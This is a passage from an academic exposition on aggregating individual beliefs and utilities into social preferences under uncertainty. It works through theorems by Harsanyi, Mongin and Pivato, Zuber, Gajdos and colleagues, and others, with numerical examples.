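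p₀ = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ
u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where p₀ and u₀ are society's probabilities and utilities, and the belief weights v₁, …, vₙ add up to 1. The two sets of weights can differ, so a council could rely mostly on a hydrologist's probabilities while counting everyone's interests equally.

The formula for utilities is Harsanyi's. The formula for beliefs is more surprising, because a condition on undisputed events restricts society's beliefs about disputed ones. The proof uses a theorem that Aleksei Lyapunov published in 1940. For each event, we list the probabilities that society and all the members give it. If the probabilities are finely divisible, these lists form a convex set. So for any two events, there is a third whose probability, according to society and each member, is halfway between the probabilities of the two.

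If every member gives an event E a probability of one half, society must do the same. If society considered E more likely than not, it would rather bet on E than on not-E for some prize, although every member would be indifferent between the two bets. Both bets are lotteries, so this would violate restricted Pareto.

Suppose each member considers E and F equally likely, though members may disagree about how likely they are. Each member's probabilities for F and not-E then add up to 1, so every member gives probability one half to an event halfway between F and not-E. If society considered F more likely than E, it would give that event a probability above one half, which we have just ruled out.

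Society's probability for an event therefore depends only on the list of the members' probabilities for it. By Lyapunov's theorem, this dependence preserves averages. If the members' list for one event is a mixture of their lists for two others, society's probability for that event is the same mixture of its probabilities for the other two. Society's probability must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, because only a weighted sum preserves averages and gives zero to the empty event. The weights add up to 1 because everyone is certain that some state is true.

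For the utilities, we use Lyapunov's theorem again to divide the states into events whose probabilities all members agree on. We can choose any probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so every lottery with stated probabilities has a matching act. Harsanyi's theorem applies to these acts.

Some of the weights may be negative. With belief weights of −0.4 for Ann and 1.4 for Bob, society would give s a probability of 0.1, though Ann gives it 0.8 and Bob 0.3. We can rule this out by requiring society to consider one event at least as likely as another whenever every member does. Even then, society could take all its beliefs and tastes from one member unless we also require every weight to be positive.

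Restricted Pareto does rule out Dietrich's geometric pooling. When A and B both assigned the second of three states a probability of 0.2, geometric pooling assigned it 0.224, whereas any weighted average of their beliefs assigns it 0.2.

### Overruling Ann and Bob

Suppose society gives Ann and Bob equal weight in both formulas. Its probability for s is (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55, and it values a grant for either of them at 1. As before, a+ and b+ are larger grants, each worth 1.1 to its recipient.

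| Act | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Society's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a if s, b if t | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| b+ if s, a+ if t | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| b if s, o if t | 0 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| o if s, b if t | 0 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Ann and Bob both strictly prefer "a if s, b if t" to "b+ if s, a+ if t", but society prefers the second, which has the larger grants. Society's preference does not depend on the figure of 0.55, because the larger grants are worth more in total whichever state is true.

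It does matter for the last two acts, which are bets for Bob's grant. Ann is indifferent between them and Bob would bet on t, but society bets on s. If society gave Ann's beliefs a weight below 0.4, it would bet on t, but it would then overrule Ann whenever the prize was her grant. At a weight of exactly 0.4, society would be indifferent, which strong Pareto also forbids.

Gilboa and colleagues thought their result had some political value. If it were impossible to represent everyone's preferences, a ruling party with a chance majority might feel excused from trying to represent the minority.

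### Other conditions that lead to an average

*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Billot and Qu, 2021) limits unanimity differently, requiring society to follow its members only when their agreement holds under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. This condition, too, is equivalent to averaging beliefs and tastes separately. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) extends such averages to members who each find several probability distributions plausible.

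None of these results determines how large each weight should be. *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism* (Billot and Qu, 2022) suggests that the weights could come from deliberation, in which members meet repeatedly and move part of the way towards one another's opinions each time. If Ann moves halfway towards Bob's opinion at each meeting and Bob moves a quarter of the way towards hers, their probabilities for s go from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.55 and 0.425, then to about 0.49 and 0.46, and eventually settle at about 0.467. This is an average of their original opinions, with a weight of one third for Ann and two thirds for Bob. Bob gets more weight because he moves less at each meeting, which is a poor guide to how much he knows.

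If Ann and Bob averaged geometrically at each meeting, they would settle at about 0.474 instead. With three or more states, geometric averaging can also lead to a consensus that is not a weighted average. Billot and Qu rule this out with a two-part Pareto condition. Society must prefer one act to another if all its members would do so using their own beliefs and society's utilities, or if all would do so using society's beliefs and their own utilities. Under either part, a difference in taste cannot cancel out a difference in belief.

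Brandl also shows that the weights are equal, for societies with at least three members and four outcomes. The theorem of Gilboa and his co-authors concerns one fixed list of preferences, whereas Brandl's conditions also govern how society responds when its members' preferences change. Suppose society is indifferent between two acts, and a member previously indifferent among all acts comes to prefer one of the two. If her new probabilities for the outcomes of both acts match those society already had, society must now prefer that act too. Requiring the probabilities to match excludes agreement like the duellists'.

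Another of Brandl's conditions weakens Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose three acts have expected utilities of 1, 0 and x for one person and 0, 1 and x for another. Under Arrow's condition, society must rank the third act in the same place whether x is 0.01 or 0.99, though it seems natural to rank it last in one case and first in the other. Brandl's condition allows the ranking to change, because it requires society to ignore only preferences about redundant acts, which are acts that every member finds exactly as good as some other act under consideration.

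The remaining conditions are that society is indifferent among all acts if everyone is, that no member can impose her beliefs on society, that small changes in members' preferences never cause a jump in society's preferences, and that it doesn't matter who holds which preferences. Only one rule satisfies all six conditions. It takes the plain average of the beliefs of everyone who has any preferences, scales each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds them up. The weights are no longer arbitrary, but Sprumont's objection applies because the scale depends on each person's best possible outcome.

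### When people care about one another

Carl, who was pleased if Ann got the grant and annoyed if Bob did, had as much claim to influence society's utilities as Ann and Bob had. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori 2026) replaces the Pareto condition with individual sovereignty, which gives preferences about other people's outcomes less influence. If two acts differ only in what happens to one person, society must follow that person's preference between them. Mori assumes that each person's utility is the sum of a part about her own outcome and a part about other people's outcomes.

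When members' beliefs differ, the condition can contradict itself. Suppose a town must choose between two drainage plans before a storm whose effect depends on the wind.

| | West wind | South wind | North wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Eli's probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Houses that plan f keeps dry | both | Dana's | neither |
| Houses that plan g keeps dry | neither | Eli's | both |

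Dana thinks Eli's house has an even chance of staying dry under either plan, so in her view the choice affects only her own house. She prefers f, which gives it a 3/4 chance instead of 1/4. Eli thinks the same about Dana's house and prefers g, which gives his own a 3/4 chance, so society cannot defer to both of them.

Mori therefore applies sovereignty only to acts whose outcomes have agreed probabilities. If at least one person cares about her own outcome, this restricted condition holds exactly when society's beliefs are a combination of its members' beliefs, with weights that add up to 1, and its utility is a positively weighted sum of the parts of their utilities that concern themselves. Carl's beliefs may still count toward society's beliefs, but his feelings about Ann and Bob are left out of its utility, except that society may use them to set the weights.

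This suits a society that wants to protect people from their neighbours' disapproval, but it also ignores generosity. Sovereignty also places no limits on how society ranks allocations when no one's outcome can change without changing someone else's. For example, if three people must share out three houses, nobody can move without someone else moving too.

### Agreement that hides what people know

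In Mongin's urn example, two people shared a probability judgment only because neither knew what the other knew. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this complementary ignorance and use it to argue against restricted Pareto. Suppose someone draws a card from a well-shuffled deck of 52 suit cards and one joker. Two players will share the winnings of a single bet, either on a suit card or on the joker. Both put the chance of a suit card at about 98%, so both prefer to bet on a suit card. One player then learns privately that the card is not black, and the other learns privately that it is not red.

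| | Red | Joker | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player who knows it is not black | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Player who knows it is not red | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The joker is an agreed event, so a society that satisfies restricted Pareto must give it a probability of 0.04 and bet on a suit card. That bet is a mistake, because a card that is neither black nor red has to be the joker. The players have the same tastes, so the mistake does not come from differences in taste and belief cancelling out. Mori's restricted condition leads to the same mistake if only one player collects the winnings.

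Geometric pooling gets this example right, because each player's zero rules out a colour and leaves only the joker. It does worse with weaker evidence. Suppose the players have independent clues, each making a different colour a hundred times less likely relative to the other cards. Someone who knew both clues would give the joker a probability of about 0.66. Geometric pooling gives about 0.16 and ordinary averaging about 0.04, because both produce a compromise between the players' opinions, while society needs to combine their evidence.

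Society could instead average the beliefs people held before they learned anything, then update. This gives the right answer, but as Mongin and Pivato point out, the averaging isn't needed. Anyone who can see the players' current probabilities can already tell that the card is the joker. *Bayesian social aggregation* makes the general point that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply restricted Pareto also knows enough to pool their private information.

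One could also say that the rule was meant only for beliefs that do not rest on private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that what counts as a starting belief is partly a matter of convention, and that the beliefs a real planner faces nearly always reflect something people have learned. This seems right for a panel of hydrologists, who will have studied different rivers. It is a weaker objection to the rule when people have seen the same evidence and still disagree, because they then have no private information for society to uncover.

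### Trusting agreement only about chances

Mongin and Pivato separate two sources of uncertainty, such as the weather and a coin toss, so that each state is a pair like "wet, heads". They assume that each person's ranking of prospects that depend only on the coin is the same whatever the weather, and that each person's ranking of prospects that depend only on the weather is the same however the coin lands. They assume the same of society's rankings. In a draft of the paper, Mongin and Pivato (2016) describe these assumptions as limited forms of P2 and P3, since they apply to each source as a whole and not to every event.

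They then require society to respect unanimity in two cases: when nothing is uncertain, and when the weather is known and only the coin is uncertain. It follows that society and all its members give the coin the same probabilities, and that society's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. The members may disagree about the weather, and society's probabilities for it need not be related to theirs. If we extend the Pareto condition to prospects that depend on the weather, everyone must have the same probabilities for the weather too, and the old conflict returns.

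The card game does not contradict this theorem. The players agree about the joker but not about red, so the draw as a whole is not a source on which they agree, and society can conclude that the card is almost certainly the joker. Mongin and Pivato acknowledge that this is not a full solution, because their rule avoids the wrong answer but does not supply the right one.

They also prove a companion result for a society that keeps the full ex ante Pareto principle. This society takes a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities and has no determinate probabilities for the weather. But it has probabilities for the coin, because everyone agrees on them. The insurer with a panel of experts would therefore still have some beliefs.

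A coin is not essential, because people who disagree about a quantity can still nearly agree about its fine detail (Pivato and Tchouante 2022, *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*). Suppose the river will peak somewhere between 0 and 1 metre above its banks. The haulier expects a high peak, with probability density 2x at height x, while the shopkeeper expects a low one, with density 2 − 2x. We ask each of them how likely it is that a given decimal digit of the height will be 4 or less.

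| Digit | Haulier | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| second | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| third | 0.4975 | 0.5025 |

They disagree strongly about the first digit, but both see a bet on the tenth as practically a coin toss. The same is true for a very wide range of beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante therefore apply Pareto only to bets of this kind. If, from some digit onwards, everyone prefers one act to another by at least a fixed margin, society must not have the opposite preference by a fixed margin. If all members rank at least one pair of lotteries the same way, society meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights.

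A planner can apply this condition without knowing anyone's exact beliefs, but to apply restricted Pareto, she has to find events on which they agree. Private information isn't a problem either, because someone who has learned the tenth digit will still regard later digits as close to a fair draw. The result also holds if people care more about every outcome in some states than in others, as the man with the gravely ill wife does.

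Like Mongin and Pivato's main theorem, this one does not restrict society's beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante consider this an advantage, because what is likely is a question of knowledge, separate from the ethical question of how to weigh people's interests. The drawback is that a planner may give wet winters a probability of 0.01 when everyone in the town puts it at 0.4 or more. She would need a separate theory of evidence to explain what was wrong with that.

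### Mixing the members' expected utilities with society's own

Except for the one in Mongin and Pivato's companion result, all these societies maximise subjective expected utility, so they overrule some preferences that everyone shares. Ceron and Vergopoulos suggest a compromise that avoids overruling some of these preferences by giving the members' expected utilities a total weight of γ and society's own expected utility a weight of 1 − γ.

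The proof treats the states as additional members. A member's utility for an act is her expected utility, and a state's is the utility society assigns to the act's outcome in that state. If one act's utility is at least as high as another's for every member and every state, society must rank the first act at least as high as the second. Harsanyi's argument, which assumes that society satisfies the expected utility axioms for lotteries, then shows that society ranks acts by a weighted sum of these utilities. The members' weights add up to γ, and dividing the states' weights by 1 − γ gives society's probabilities.

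Suppose γ = 1/2 for Ann and Bob's society, and society's probability for s is the average, 0.55. The last row replaces the larger grants with grants worth 2 to the recipient.

| Act | Ann | Bob | Sum of the two | Society's own expected utility | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a if s, b if t | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| reversed, grants worth 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.825 |
| reversed, grants worth 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

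When the reversed grants are worth 1.1, society goes along with Ann and Bob and violates statewise dominance, since the larger grants are better for society in both states. When the reversed grants are worth 2, society overrules Ann and Bob and violates ex ante Pareto.

Ceron and Vergopoulos show that this is unavoidable. If the members' tastes are diverse and the members who count have different beliefs, society satisfies ex ante Pareto in full only when γ is 1, and statewise dominance only when γ is 0. P3 holds exactly when statewise dominance does. So when γ is between 0 and 1, society satisfies P2 but not full ex ante Pareto, statewise dominance or P3.

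When γ is strictly between 0 and 1, society's ranking determines γ and society's own probabilities, unlike under the plain weighted sum. But society does not bet according to those probabilities. With γ = 1/2, it acts as if s had a probability of 0.675 when the prize is Ann's grant and 0.425 when it is Bob's. Society's own probabilities also need not come from its members, because the planner in effect joins society as an extra member with a weight of 1 − γ and can hold any beliefs.

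## Societies that hold several probability distributions at once

When Ann gives s a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3, society could admit that it doesn't know who is right and consider every probability from 0.3 to 0.8 instead of choosing one. A society that does this and acts cautiously will usually violate P2. One might hope that giving up P2 would also end the conflict between Savage's axioms and the members' unanimous preferences.

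### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known case against P2 for a single person. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a bet pays 1 if the ball has a winning colour.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| on black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
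| on red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| on black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. The bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so this pattern violates P2. No single probability for black can explain these choices either, because that probability would have to be below 1/3 for the first choice and above 1/3 for the second. Economists call the dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion, and Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, count it among the best-known regularities in how people choose under risk and uncertainty.

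Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a model of such choices in 1989. A person has a set P of probability distributions that she considers plausible, and she ranks acts by their maxmin expected utility, which is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in P gives them:

V(f) = min over p in P of [p(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + … + p(sₙ)·u(f(sₙ))].

For the urn, P contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3. The last column of the table then gives V for each bet, and these values match the choices people make.

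The economist Truman Bewley used the same kind of set differently. In his model,

f ≽ g if and only if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every p in P.

Someone with Bewley's preferences cannot rank the bet on red against the bet on black, because red has the higher expected utility under some distributions and black under others. Her preferences satisfy P2, since the outcomes that two acts share cancel under each distribution, but they violate the part of P1 that requires her to compare any two acts. If P contains only one distribution, both models reduce to SEU.

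### Reading a grid by rows and by columns

P3 and P4 each conflict with strong Pareto even without P2, so dropping P2 does not help a society that keeps either of them. Suppose instead that society keeps only strict statewise dominance, under which improving an act's outcome in any one state makes the act better. We can write the utilities that an act gives Ann and Bob as a grid.

| | State s | State t |
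|---|---|---|
| Ann | x | y |
| Bob | z | w |

Strong Pareto lets us evaluate the grid person by person. Ann's own ranking of acts turns her row into a number A(x, y), Bob's turns his into B(z, w), and society's value depends only on these two numbers. Statewise dominance lets us evaluate the grid state by state. Society values the outcome in s at S(x, z) and the outcome in t at S(y, w), with the same function S for both because it ranks outcomes in the same way in every state. Both methods have to give the same ranking, so with suitable scales

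F(A(x, y), B(z, w)) = G(S(x, z), S(y, w)).

We assume only that all the functions are continuous and increase in each argument, and that the four utilities can vary freely. We don't assume P2 or use probabilities, so A and B could be maxmin scores, for example.

The equation turns out to be very restrictive. Consider the two cells that share neither a row nor a column, such as y (Ann in t) and z (Bob in s). Suppose society would just accept a certain loss to Ann in t in return for a certain gain to Bob in s. We can carry out this exchange in two steps that pass through x:

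1. Lower y and raise x by enough to make up for it in Ann's own ranking.
2. Lower x to where it was and raise z by the agreed amount.

The first step changes only Ann's row, so Bob's row does not affect whether it is fair. The second changes only the column for s, so the column for t does not affect it. Therefore w makes no difference to the exchange. We could also make the same exchange using w instead of x, first compensating for the lower y with a higher w in the column for t, and then trading w for z within Bob's row. Neither of those steps depends on x. So the terms on which society trades Ann's utility in t for Bob's utility in s do not depend on x or w.

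The same is true of the other diagonal, and it was true of the rows and columns from the start. A similar exchange covers changes in three cells at once. Debreu's theorem then applies to the four cells, and society must rank grids by a sum with a separate term for each:

φ₁(x) + φ₂(y) + φ₃(z) + φ₄(w).

According to Denti and Pomatto, Gyula Maksa proved that equations of this form have only such additive solutions. The argument extends to more people and more states. A ranking that adds up its columns satisfies P2, so a society cannot give up P2 while keeping strong Pareto and statewise dominance.

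We can go further if outcomes include lotteries and everyone, including society, ranks lotteries by expected utility. By Harsanyi's theorem, S is then a weighted sum, and we can choose the scales so that S(x, z) is x + z. In state s, another unit of utility for Ann must be worth exactly as much to society as another unit for Bob, however much each already has. This is possible only if φ₁ and φ₃ are straight lines with the same slope, which we can call πₛ. In state t, φ₂ and φ₄ must also share a slope, πₜ. Leaving out constants, society's value is

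πₛ·x + πₜ·y + πₛ·z + πₜ·w.

By the Pareto condition, Ann's ranking must agree with the part of this sum in her row, πₛ·x + πₜ·y. So she maximises expected utility and considers the odds of s against t to be πₛ to πₜ, and so does Bob. We initially allowed them almost any attitude to uncertainty, but have now ruled out both ambiguity aversion and disagreement about the odds.

### What happens to cautious members

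Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proved this for any finite number of people and states. His theorem covers all complete, transitive and continuous rankings that satisfy statewise dominance and order lotteries by expected utility. Maxmin and most other well-known models of ambiguity aversion produce such rankings. He also assumes that for each member there are two outcomes that she is not indifferent between but every other member is. Under strong Pareto, society can have a ranking of this kind only if all the members maximise SEU and have the same probabilities. Society then maximises SEU using those probabilities and a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's original theorem.

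Zuber credits the idea of combining the two kinds of separability to Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin (2004), in *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*. They proved three impossibility results for people whose subjective probabilities may vary. They found more possibilities when everyone accepts the same objective probabilities. The members' rankings can then follow expected utility or some versions of prospect theory, in which people give probabilities more or less weight than they should. The additive formula allows this because it does not by itself require each term to be a probability times a utility.

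In their theorem about grids, Mongin and Pivato reached Zuber's conclusion independently, and without needing lotteries as outcomes.

Gajdos and colleagues had already shown that cautious members cause problems for aggregation even when they agree exactly about what is plausible. Suppose Ann and Bob both consider any probability for s between 1/4 and 3/4 plausible and rank acts by their lowest expected utility. As before, a is a grant for Ann and b is a grant for Bob.

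| Act | Ann's lowest expected utility | Bob's lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| a for sure | 1 | 0 |
| b for sure | 0 | 1 |
| a if s, b if t | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b if s, a if t | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| fair coin toss for the grant | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both members strictly prefer the coin toss to "a if s, b if t". Suppose society considers a and b equally good. By statewise dominance, "a if s, b if t" is as good as a for sure. If society ranks lotteries by expected utility, the coin toss is also as good as a for sure. Society is therefore indifferent between the coin toss and "a if s, b if t", even though both members strictly prefer the coin toss. If society preferred one grant to the other, we could adjust their sizes to make them equally good, as in the argument about P3.

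The general proof measures each person's caution by adding her values for "a if s, b if t" and "b if s, a if t", then subtracting her values for a and for b. The result is zero for anyone who maximises SEU. Ann's is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1 − 0 = −1/2, and Bob's is the same. In the models that Gajdos and colleagues study, the result is a fixed multiple of the gap between the person's values for a and b. Society values a and b equally, so its result must be zero. But under Pareto, society's value is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's, so its result must also be negative. Both can hold only if the fixed multiple is zero, so nobody with weight in society's sum can be cautious.

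State-dependent utility let the society keep the weighted sum when members maximised SEU with different probabilities. It does not help here, because the theorem of Gajdos and colleagues already allows utilities to vary with the state. They do find that the society can add up the members' scores if members have the same tastes and differ only in their beliefs or their caution, such as experts who all want to maximise an insurer's profit.

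A society that holds several probability distributions can also add up the scores when tastes differ, if it gives up more than P2. With equal weights, getting a for sure and getting b for sure are each worth 1 to such a society, while "a if s, b if t" and its reverse are each worth 1/2. The society satisfies strong Pareto, but it prefers a in state s if it would give a in state t, and b in state s if it would give b in state t. This is the opposite of Diamond's preference for spreading the chances. The society also violates statewise dominance, because it considers a and b equally good but ranks a mixture of them lower. Gajdos and colleagues point out that such a society has no complete ranking of acts given an event, so it cannot reason case by case.

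### Agreeing to hedge

The coin toss looks like another duel, since Ann and Bob agree for opposite reasons. Ann dislikes "a if s, b if t" because s may be unlikely, and Bob dislikes it because t may be unlikely. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, call this spurious hedging.

Their main example is a country with a fishing industry and a technology industry. If the sea warms by 3 degrees or more, predators will wipe out the fish. The technology firms have developed an expensive defence that would protect the fish in that case but reduce the catch if the sea warms less. In one version, the technology firms expect 2 degrees of warming and want the country to buy the defence because they would build it. The fishing firms expect at least 4 degrees and want the protection, so the two industries' agreement is a familiar kind of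 spurious unanimity.

In another version, both industries consider anything from 2 to 4 degrees plausible, and both judge plans by the worst case. They still agree to install the defence, and now they also agree about the facts. But the fishing firms want the defence only as a hedge. If a neighbouring country promised to let them fish in its safer waters after a large rise in temperature, they would already be protected against the worst case and would no longer support the defence.

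Restricting the Pareto principle to people with the same beliefs would not exclude this agreement. Danan and colleagues instead ask society to respect only unambiguous preferences, which hold under every distribution the person considers plausible. The fishing firms' preference does not qualify, because they would be better off without the defence if the sea warmed by 2 degrees. Nor does Ann's preference for the coin toss, because "a if s, b if t" is better for her if s has probability 3/4. A person's unambiguous preferences follow Bewley's formula, so the question is what the Pareto principle requires of society when its members may be unable to rank some acts.

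### A belief that everyone can accept

Suppose that Ann considers any probability for s from 0.4 to 0.9 plausible, and Bob any from 0.2 to 0.5. If society gives both of them positive weight, it may use only the probabilities that both accept, from 0.4 to 0.5. Danan and colleagues prove in general that, under Pareto, society's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its set of distributions lies within each member's set if that member has positive weight.

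A comparison between the bet "a if s, o if t" and a wheel of fortune that gives Ann the grant with probability 0.35 shows why society cannot also consider 0.3 plausible. The bet is better for Ann under every distribution she considers plausible, and Bob is indifferent, so society must rank the bet at least as high as the wheel. But the bet is worse than the wheel if s has probability 0.3, so a society that also considered 0.3 plausible could not rank the two.

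Society must therefore be able to make every comparison that a member can make about her own affairs, so it may be more certain of the facts than any member is. If the members have exactly one distribution in common, society has to maximise SEU with that distribution, even if none of them is sure of it. A member who has a single probability for every event forces it on everyone else. If the members have no distribution in common, society has to ignore at least one of them. This happens, for example, when Ann is certain that an event has probability 0.8 and Bob is certain that it has probability 0.3. Incomplete preferences therefore reduce the original conflict, because people's beliefs only have to overlap rather than be identical.

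One might hope to soften it further by letting people consider some distributions more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, uses a model in which

f ≽ g if and only if f's expected utility under p, plus c(p), is at least g's, for every p.

Here c(p) is a nonnegative allowance, zero for the distributions a person considers most plausible and larger for those she takes less seriously. So f can do worse than g under a far-fetched distribution and still be preferred. If the allowance is always either zero or infinite, this is Bewley's model.

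By the same reasoning as with the wheel, society's allowance for each distribution must be at least as large as each member's allowance multiplied by her weight. Suppose Ann considers a probability of 0.50 for s most plausible, Bob considers 0.51 most plausible, and each makes only a tiny allowance for the other's figure. If both have positive weight, society's allowance must be above zero for every probability. If the smallest allowance were 0.01, for example, society would rank a sure outcome worth 1 at least as high as one worth 1.01. This is absurd, so either Ann or Bob must have no weight.

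So everyone who counts must agree on at least one most plausible distribution. This is a stronger condition than overlapping sets, and it removes much of the advantage that Bewley's model seemed to offer, since people who differ slightly are as hard to reconcile as people who differ greatly. The model also gives up transitivity in general, because each comparison allows a small shortfall, and over a chain of comparisons the shortfalls can add up to more than the allowance. Nakamura thinks that describing degrees of plausibility requires giving up something of this kind, but admits that this is more controversial for a society than for a person.

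### What silence tells a society

The standard Pareto condition ignores people who cannot rank two acts. Kurata and Nakamura argue that the absence of a ranking is also informative. They propose a dual condition, under which if no member ranks act f at least as high as act g, society must not do so either.

In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to one and −70 to the other, and the state determines which of them gains. Both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for either state. Each politician expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform when the state in which he gains has probability 0.8, so neither ranks the status quo at least as high as the reform. By the dual condition, society must not do so either. But the politicians' utilities from the reform sum to −40 in both states, so a society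 that adds up their utilities prefers the status quo whatever probabilities it assigns to the states.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that under the dual condition, society can give positive weight to several people with independent tastes only if they all hold the same single distribution. Otherwise one member's tastes decide everything. Sharing a set of several distributions, which is enough under standard Pareto, is not enough here. They attribute the result to spurious unanimity, which seems right. Each politician refuses to endorse the status quo because he thinks he might be the one to gain, just as each duellist thought he would win. The theorem is therefore a better argument against the dual condition than against giving everyone positive weight.

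### Sets made from averages

If the Pareto condition applies only where tastes agree, members no longer need to have a belief in common. Danan and colleagues restrict the condition to acts for which all members rank the outcomes, and lotteries over those outcomes, in the same way. They assume only that, for some pair of outcomes, everyone strictly prefers the same one. The restricted condition then holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and each distribution in society's set is a weighted average of distributions that members consider plausible. This resembles the single averaged belief that restricted Pareto produced, except that society may hold many averages at once.

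Society may also keep very few distributions. Suppose the reform is now worth 30 to both politicians in the good state and −70 in the bad one, so that it breaks even if the good state has a probability of 0.7. One politician considers 0.6 to 0.8 plausible and the other 0.2 to 0.3, so society may choose any set between 0.2 and 0.8. If it keeps only 0.8, it will prefer the reform, although one politician rejects it and the other isn't sure. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by applying their dual condition to acts on which tastes agree. Society's set must then contain some average of the members' distributions for every way of picking one plausible distribution from each member. If we pick 0.6 and 0.3, society's set must include a probability between them. The reform has a negative expected value at any such probability, so society can no longer endorse it. If all members have the same set,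 the two conditions together make society adopt exactly that set.

In *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors* (Alon and Gayer 2016), the members maximise SEU, while society uses maxmin expected utility, ranking each act by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. Alon and Gayer impose one Pareto condition on lotteries and another on judgments about how likely events are. Together, these conditions are equivalent to society's utility function being a weighted average of the members' and its set containing only weighted averages of their probabilities. If all members give an event the same probability, so does every distribution in the set. As Alon and Gayer put it, society adds no ambiguity "beyond disagreement on beliefs."

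Suppose Ann and Bob's society uses every weighted average of 0.8 and 0.3 as a probability of s, and values a grant for either of them at 1. The bet "a if s, o if t" is worth p to society if s has probability p. The lowest p in the set is 0.3, so V = 0.3. The opposite bet, "o if s, a if t", is worth 1 − p, which is lowest when p is 0.8, so V = 0.2. The society with a single averaged belief valued these bets at 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1. The cautious society's values add up to only 0.5, because it evaluates each bet using the probability that makes that bet worth least.

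This society satisfies P2 when there are only two states. To find a violation, we need more states, so we add a fair coin toss independent of s and t.

| Act | s, heads | t, heads | s, tails | t, tails | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | a | o | o | o | 0.15 |
| g | o | a | o | o | 0.10 |
| f′ | a | o | a | o | 0.30 |
| g′ | o | a | a | o | 0.50 |

Within each pair, the acts differ only if the coin lands heads. In that case, f and f′ bet on s, while g and g′ bet on t. Society prefers f to g but g′ to f′, which violates P2. What happens on tails matters because g′ bets on t after heads and on s after tails, so it has an even chance of winning whatever the probability of s.

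Society also overrules Ann here, although she is the only person with a stake in her grant and, by her own probability, f′ is worth 0.8 to her and g′ only 0.5. The conditions on society permit this because people disagree about s. They also permit a smaller set of probabilities, such as 0.55 alone, so they do not require society to be this cautious. With that single probability, society would satisfy P2 and prefer f′ to g′, as Ann does.

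Alon and Gayer need a further axiom to make society use the whole range of averages. Li (2022), in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, gets the same result from one condition. Society must rank f at least as high as g if there is some plausible belief q such that everyone does at least as well from f under every plausible belief as from g under q, with a matching clause for strict preference. A maxmin society satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and it uses every plausible belief. In the table, g′ gives Ann 0.5 under every belief, while f′ gives her only 0.3 if s has probability 0.3, and Bob gets 0 from either. So the condition directly requires society to rank g′ at least as high as f′. The condition is simpler than Alon and Gayer's axioms, but it assumes caution, because it compares the first act at its worst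 with the second act under a belief chosen to make the second look bad.

Violating P2 also makes it hard for society to keep to its plans. Suppose it chooses g′ and the coin lands heads, but nobody yet knows whether s or t is true. If society applies the maxmin rule again at this point, its bet on t is worth 0.2 and a bet on s would be worth 0.3, so it switches. If the coin lands tails, it keeps its bet on s. Society therefore ends up betting on s whichever way the coin lands, which is f′, the option it ranked below g′. To keep to g′ after heads, it would have to take into account the bet on s that it would have held on tails, much as Machina's mother remembers that both children had a chance in the draw.
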